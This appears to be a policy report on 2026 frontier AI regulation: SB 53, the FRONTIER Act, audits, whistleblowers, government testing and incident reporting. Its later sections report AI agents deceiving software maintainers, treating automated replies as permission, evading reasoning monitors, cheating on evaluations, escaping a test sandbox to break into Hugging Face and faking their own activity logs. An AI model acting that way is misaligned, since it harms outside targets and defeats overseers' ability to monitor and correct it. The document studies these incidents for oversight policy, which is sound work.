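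An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by the model at that level of risk. OpenAI replied that it had meant this to apply only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and maintained that it had complied. Outsiders could raise the issue only because OpenAI had published its framework, but OpenAI was still the first to interpret its own ambiguous wording.

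SB 53's duties had applied for only eleven months by December 2026, and one public dispute is little evidence of how well companies comply. Ziosi focuses more on how to implement the law than on evaluating it. Several basic design choices remain open, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. California also needs more capacity to evaluate models and a plan in case AI fully automates AI research. The law's clearest effect so far has been on other legislatures. CSIS lists related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws in New York and Illinois.

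### The FRONTIER Act and state law

Congress has been working on a federal version. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan 269-page discussion draft. It covered subjects from fraud to job losses and would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

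The bill would place more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would report safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. Large developers would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor every year. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body that judges whether their safety measures are adequate. A new Commerce official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which could stop companies from making empty promises. The bill also contains an emergency power to halt models.

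These duties would take time to come into effect. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the rules for frameworks and for licensing IVOs would be due by 28 December. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditor by the same day in July 2028, so the auditor might have no record of compliance to examine. If Commerce licensed the first IVO in June 2028, very large developers would have until June 2029 to hire one, and the first assessment might not appear until the end of 2029.

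The most disputed part of the bill is pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets, but a court could read "new" to mean obligations created after the federal law, which would leave California's SB 53 standing. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI.

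On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces this clause with a federal minimum standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could keep or pass stricter laws. For example, if the federal law required one audit a year and Illinois required two, Illinois could keep its second audit under the outline but not under the original clause.

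Industry groups want a single standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which states enacted 131 in 2025, so it doesn't measure the cost of three similar laws on frontier safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate at which the association's president, Matt Schruers, stressed the burden of conflicting definitions and requirements. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies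 a common standard without a broad ban on state laws.

The November 2026 elections improved a stricter bill's chances in Congress but not at the White House. Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The current bill lapses in January 2027, and Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte's support. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

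### Auditing the plan and assessing the plan

An audit establishes whether a company followed its framework, while an assessment establishes whether the framework and the company's other safety measures are good enough. A developer that promises one easy test and runs it passes the audit but should fail the assessment. An auditor would catch a developer that has an excellent plan but ignores half of it.

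An assessor needs a standard to judge against. The FRONTIER Act defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. At a 10% chance, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The test also ignores the fact that the company collects much of a model's benefit while people outside it would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

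An IVO would report at least every six months and would cover internal use as well as released models. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another 7 days to give its opinion of the response. The bill sets fines for refusing access, missing a report or misleading officials, but none for remaining below the acceptable level. The Commerce Department would write the rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

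Under the IVO model, a government sets the goal and competing private bodies work out how to measure progress towards it. These bodies can hire specialists at market salaries and update their methods faster than an agency can change a regulation. LawAI notes that the June discussion draft would have had CAISI administer a similar system. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license such bodies and given the developers they certified a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given companies a reason to volunteer, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win compensation if the certifier made a mistake. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the IVO, which people harmed by a model could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public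 register for auditors of all kinds of AI systems and a way to report their misconduct.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, in line with Trump's preference for "self-policing". Voluntary audits can start before any of the FRONTIER Act's measures, and could help auditors develop their methods. But a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break no law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing, wants audits to be mandatory for all frontier developers. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

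### Payment, access and the supply of auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent bribes, but the auditor is still under pressure to be lenient, since it may not get next year's contract if it writes a harsh report.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally picked and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The risk from an AI model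 is much harder to measure than pollution, so a second reading is less likely to catch a lenient AI auditor, which makes independent assignment more important. Commerce could assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers, since the bill already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of registration.

The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This discourages leniency, but it may also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

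Auditors can only judge the evidence they can see. Financial auditors routinely work from internal records, while outside evaluators of AI have often had little more than access to the model and the developer's own account of its tests. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and IVOs access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer could still restrict a compliance auditor's note-taking and require it to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to prove a finding later. Security restrictions on an IVO, however, must be narrow, and its report must describe any important limits on its access.

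The bill is inconsistent about how much of a compliance audit the government sees. One clause entitles officials to the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Congress should keep the second requirement, because under the first alone a company could redact the finding that officials most need.

The supply of auditors may limit all of these schemes. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already examine models at developers' invitation, but judging a whole company's security, internal use and decision-making takes a wider range of skills. If five companies each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment occupied eight specialists for three months, the work would require 20 full-time specialists. Even 20 may be hard to find, because they must understand frontier training well and be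 independent of the companies that employ most people with that knowledge. They would also have to monitor developers between reports.

Such people often move between policy research, AI companies and government. Since finishing their work on the Carnegie report, for example, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Banning auditors from joining a company they have recently audited would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might also discourage good candidates.

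The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which lists third-party audits as one obligation among several even though they depend on other things being in place first. The FRONTIER Act handles the order better, because the duty to hire an IVO begins only after Commerce has licensed one with capacity to take the work. It also requires an annual report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. If only one qualified, it would assess every very large developer and could miss the same problems at all of them, but if many qualified, companies could choose the most lenient.

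### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its published plan or keeps from its auditor. For example, a developer might give the auditor a model's final test results but not those from an earlier run in which the model crossed a danger threshold. The auditor would not know to ask for that run, but the engineer who carried it out could report it.

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief directors every quarter.

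The definition leaves out contractors and most other staff. An engineer on a product team who found a hidden test result could rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a crime or a breach of regulations. But that law might not cover reports of a dangerous practice that broke no rule, and because there are few substantive rules for frontier models, many dangerous practices would be legal.

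New York's RAISE Act added no comparable protection for whistleblowers. The June discussion draft in Congress included it, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not. California's version would probably survive the bill's pre-emption clause, because the clause covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. In the EU, whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

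Legal protection does not remove the financial risk of speaking up. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An employee may also know only some of the facts and mistake a failed experiment for a cover-up, or disclose details that help an attacker. A confidential channel to officials with technical staff reduces both dangers. Auditors could also receive reports this way if the law let employees contact them directly and entitled the auditors to request any records an employee described.

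## Government testing of models before release

Government testers examine the model itself, while auditors and whistleblowers can show how a company reaches its decisions. The testers give the model a task, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets.

Under voluntary early access, a developer chooses whether to let officials test a model before release. Under mandatory testing, it must let them test the model but can still release it on schedule, whatever they find. Under licensing, it can't release the model until officials approve. S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill that lapsed, came close to licensing, whereas the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would only make testing mandatory.

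Britain and the United States both rely on AI companies to give them access to models voluntarily. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's help to AI companies and other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He did not announce a requirement to accept it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2026 lets a developer give the government access to a model that has crossed the classified cyber benchmark described earlier, for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the 30 days are a maximum, not a waiting period. A developer could give officials three days and still be within the order. If it gave them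 the full 30 days and then spent a month with its partners, the model would reach the public about 60 days after officials first saw it.

Section 3(c) rules out using that part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The restriction applies to developing models as well as releasing them. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from signing a different order.

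An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and the draft that Trump abandoned set the window at 90 days. He pulled out hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks later called the shorter, 30-day window a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. He added that the framework should cover only models with a meaningful jump in cyber ability, not incremental versions.

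According to Latham & Watkins, the agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. An official said that month that it was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The White House still had not published it by 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework apparently hasn't stopped all such sharing, since UK AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November.

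Conner also calls the system "de facto" licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says more mildly that the order is voluntary in form but creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release. A company may also find it hard to refuse a government that can hurt it in other ways. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, and the order gives no criteria for choosing them (Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that the administration could use this against companies it is in conflict with. Representative Don Beyer makes the opposite complaint, that the order leaves release decisions to companies (JURIST's *Trump signs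 executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Publishing the framework would help settle how voluntary it is.

CAISI has a role in the framework, but the White House planned to bring three of the agency's senior officials under its own direction (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The administration has also renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders now learn much more from British tests than from American ones.

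### How CAISI and UK AISI test a model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) get early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. They measure what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm, whether its safeguards hold, and what it does without being asked. In 2025, for example, CAISI tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf, before and after its release. It found two new vulnerabilities, which looked useless to an attacker until the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using (OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)).

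Other tests are more like exams. The company Scale AI worked with CAISI to build a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The best of about 30 models got roughly 67% right. Scale says it withheld the data from developers (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model could carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt.

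AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's overall average implies that its seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps.

With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one complete takeover. The network had no defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. The model failed on a second network with industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems,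 so the failure is little evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

A government could use this result to warn small organisations, fund their defences and decide who should get the model first. The result would be a weaker reason to ban the model, because the test did not show that the model could defeat a well-defended network.

In September UK AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders without being asked to while doing a security task. The testers used a simulated internet and ran the model without its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. They looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install.

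In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on an outside target, so unclear instructions can't explain every case.

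OpenAI's own figures gave the opposite ranking, with Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never doing so. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's longer system card included independent findings of such attacks, but the launch announcement did not. The tests used different tasks, so both results can be correct. But an official who saw only the announcement would have thought the newer model safer in this respect.

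Given AISI's result, a government could ask OpenAI how it contains agents it runs internally without the filters, warn the volunteers who maintain open-source software about fake contributors, and repeat the test on the next model.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company over a long period and don't have to wait for a nearly finished model. They could examine early versions, failed tests and internal use, whereas the auditors in the previous section mainly judge a company's plans and safety measures.

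Both pledges are voluntary, and no American law enforces them. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). A law could settle the most important terms: who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can see every internal model, and whether they can warn the government without the company's consent. If they needed that consent, a company could learn about a danger from its evaluators and keep it secret.

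### Should a release need a licence?

Supporters of licensing often compare AI models with medicines and aircraft. The argument runs as follows:

1. A dangerous model could kill or injure people who never chose to use it.
2. Customers and bystanders can't judge the danger for themselves.
3. The developer profits from an early release but bears only part of the harm.
4. Governments already require approval for medicines and aircraft for these reasons.
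5. They should therefore require it for the most capable models.

The first three premises hold reasonably well for frontier models. The comparison is weaker on what a regulator can find out. Under American aviation rules, catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate the rate from the failure rates of parts. Nobody can make such an estimate for a language model. UK AISI wrote to the prime minister in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*). A licensing office would then have to refuse such systems or approve them without good evidence.

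More testing would help only up to a point. If testers run a model *n* times and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 runs without a failure. At $168 and 15.4 hours per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network, that would cost about $5 million and take 19 days with 1,000 runs at a time. A government could afford this, but the formula holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an attacker will look for requests the testers never tried.

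National licensing is harder to enforce for models than for aircraft, because a country can keep an unapproved aircraft out of its airspace, but anyone can download an open model. UK AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap persists, an American licence that delayed a model for a year would not keep similar abilities from attackers for that long.

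América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* contrasts AI testing with the US government's car crash tests, whose results officials publish and use to set national standards. But American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need a licence for each new model. Crash tests therefore support the case for common standards and public results, which the United States could adopt for AI without a licensing system.

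US drug rules also offer a useful compromise. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration and waits 30 days, after which it can begin unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would give officials a deadline, so they could not delay a model by failing to act. It could apply before risky internal use as well as before release. Officials could still favour one company over another, so the law would have to limit the grounds for an objection. A rule limited to models that cross a specific danger threshold is easier to defend than a licence for every frontier model.

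### Why test results can mislead

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which AISI called the main limitation of its Astra findings. This could make the measured attack rate either too low or too high. For example, if Astra recognised the simulation in half its runs and never attacked in those, it attacked in about 58% of the others. But if it attacked only because it had worked out that the people in the simulation weren't real, the rate in real use would be zero.

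An accident at UK AISI makes the second explanation less reassuring. In July 2026 the institute ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges and found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and tried unsuccessfully to deceive a real software maintainer. AISI is unsure how far the model knew that its targets were real, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The accident also shows that testers need their own secure facilities.

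It is difficult to hide the clues that tip a model off to a test. In April, UK AISI put an agent in a sealed environment and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. But OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read this reasoning, mostly in experiments that instructed them to do so. OpenAI later added a statement to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

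Scores can be wrong for simpler reasons. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make a model look more skilled than it is. Limits on computing power can make a model look less skilled, and AISI found that raising those limits changed both measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

Testers are also running out of hard tasks. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity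 simulation*).

These results have caveats because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, some Windows defences were off, and no security team was watching (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). Irregular, a private testing company, found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, though it scored 100% on simulated network attacks (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). When two models both succeed every time, testers can compare them only by speed and cost. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Judging by its version number, GPT-6.2 Astra is an incremental version, the kind that Sacks wanted to exclude from the American framework.

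A 30-day window before release is long enough to run existing tests but not to build a new one that takes five months. It may also not cover the period in which the developer discovers the danger. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026) and began releasing the model on 3 September. A 30-day window ending that day would have opened on 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion.

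If testing is tied to release, a model that the company only uses internally may also never be tested. OpenAI says that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test. Evaluators embedded in the company are better placed than officials to see such models, if the company gives them access.

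### Time to patch before others catch up

Testing can be useful even if the release goes ahead on schedule, because officials and trusted partners with early access can use a model to find software flaws before attackers have it. The June order set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. Anthropic had already tried early access privately with Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws. It gave the model to about 50 organisations in April and expanded access to about 200 in June.

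Thirty days is a short time to fix vulnerable software worldwide. If organisations fixed half of their remaining vulnerable systems each month, 50% would still be vulnerable after 30 days, 6% after four months and less than 1% after seven months. The 4 to 7 months before open models catch up may therefore matter more than the government's 30 days, if safeguards on closed models hold. AISI cautions that its estimate of this lag does not predict how quickly open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

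Defenders can use that time only if someone warns them. UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra's unrequested attacks 25 days after the model's release. It published the Zero Energy results two weeks after the model went on sale, although the prime minister had seen them slightly earlier (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). Testers could warn operators of critical systems before a release without naming the model or describing the attack.

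Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to Zero Energy by telling organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and take offline any old equipment they can't patch or monitor (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The test gave organisations a reason to follow it sooner, but a hospital that can't afford to replace its old equipment would need further help.

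## Reporting safety incidents

Pre-release tests show what a model might do, and incident reports tell officials what one has already done. Suppose a company tests an agent on a network that should be sealed, but a flaw in one program lets traffic out to the internet. The flaw is a software vulnerability, whether or not anything ever uses it. If the agent gets out and tries to log in to a hospital's servers, which happen to be offline for maintenance, the company has had a near miss. If the agent gets in, it has had an incident. A routine risk report, such as the summary of risks from internal use that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes, is due on a schedule even if nothing has gone wrong. (Cal OES is California's Office of Emergency Services.)

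### What each law counts as an incident

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
2. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or is injured as a result.
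3. Loss of control of a frontier model, again only if someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it.

If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, therefore, nobody would have to report it unless someone had been hurt. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, keeps the four kinds of incident but would require reports of theft and loss of control even if nobody had been killed or injured.

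| Law or bill | What it covers | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's list | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force; code voluntary) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
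| FRONTIER Act (bill) | California's list, mostly without the injury requirement | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Commerce Department; police for the 24-hour report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or a reasonable belief; sooner if danger is imminent or ongoing | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders |

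CSIS notes that New York sets a single 72-hour limit, while California and Europe have tiered deadlines. The EU code allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Illinois's SB 315 largely follows California's approach, but its outside auditors might also find incidents that the company missed.

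The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has the broadest definition of a reportable incident. A developer would have to report a model that merely tried to circumvent a safeguard or gain unauthorised access. The bill exempts behaviour during a test only if the test was designed to elicit the behaviour and was its only cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

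Moran's bill also covers capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so part of it is a duty to report test results. One clause covers a model that shows, "when unprompted", that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research. That wording could defeat the clause's purpose. Researchers normally tell their agents what to do, so a company whose agents ran most of its experiments might never have to report it.

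The bill's near-miss clause applies only when luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. If a developer's own safeguards stopped a thief who had no credible prospect of getting the model weights, the company would not have to report the attempt. This would reduce paperwork, but officials would learn less about which safeguards work.

Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and others that found three gaps in both SB 53 and the EU regime. Neither requires reports of near misses, adds up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, or lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Not adding up incidents could matter a great deal for agents, which can repeat an attack with little effort. If a model's agents stole $2 million from each of 600 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a regulator that treated each theft as a separate incident would find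 none near California's $1 billion threshold.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best test of these definitions is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. The main events were:

- **May:** OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.
- **June and July:** Agents in an internal hacking test exploited a software flaw and reached the internet.
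- **9–13 July:** The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions online and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems. These figures come from Hugging Face, as quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, announced it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report.
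- **21 July:** OpenAI announced this publicly.
- **10 August:** A Cal OES official told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.
- **Late August:** METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, published an outside investigation.

OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. The test machines could reach only an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and used stolen credentials to get in. They also left one another messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents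 found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

SB 53's exclusion for tests appears only in the item on deception and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so it falls outside the exclusion, although KQED says that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception to evade the developer's monitoring. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, but would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Cal OES gave its opinion before the investigators published their finding about the logs.

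The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the break-in as a loss of control, but the bill doesn't define the term. When legislators raised the issue at the August hearing, OpenAI's witness said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings and declined to classify the case (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)). Moran's bill would have avoided that argument, because unauthorised access alone is enough for it to apply.

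If the reporting periods had started on 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, on 27 July under Moran's bill and on 4 August under SB 53, which allows 15 days. Under the EU code, the deadline would have been 25 July if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before any of these dates. It also told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

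Earlier notice could have helped most in May. If the irregular activity included attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI recognised them as such, a law like Moran's would have required a report by 7 June. Officials would then have had a month before the attack to ask whether the test network could reach the internet, and to tell other developers to check theirs. But outsiders still don't know exactly what OpenAI saw. The company limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 26 June–13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or response had worked.

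### Breaches that came to light months later

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Its witness at the August hearing said that Claude had not escaped from a sealed network. An outside evaluator had left internet access on by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that it had none. The targets' names resembled those of the fictional companies in the test, and Claude got in using basic techniques.

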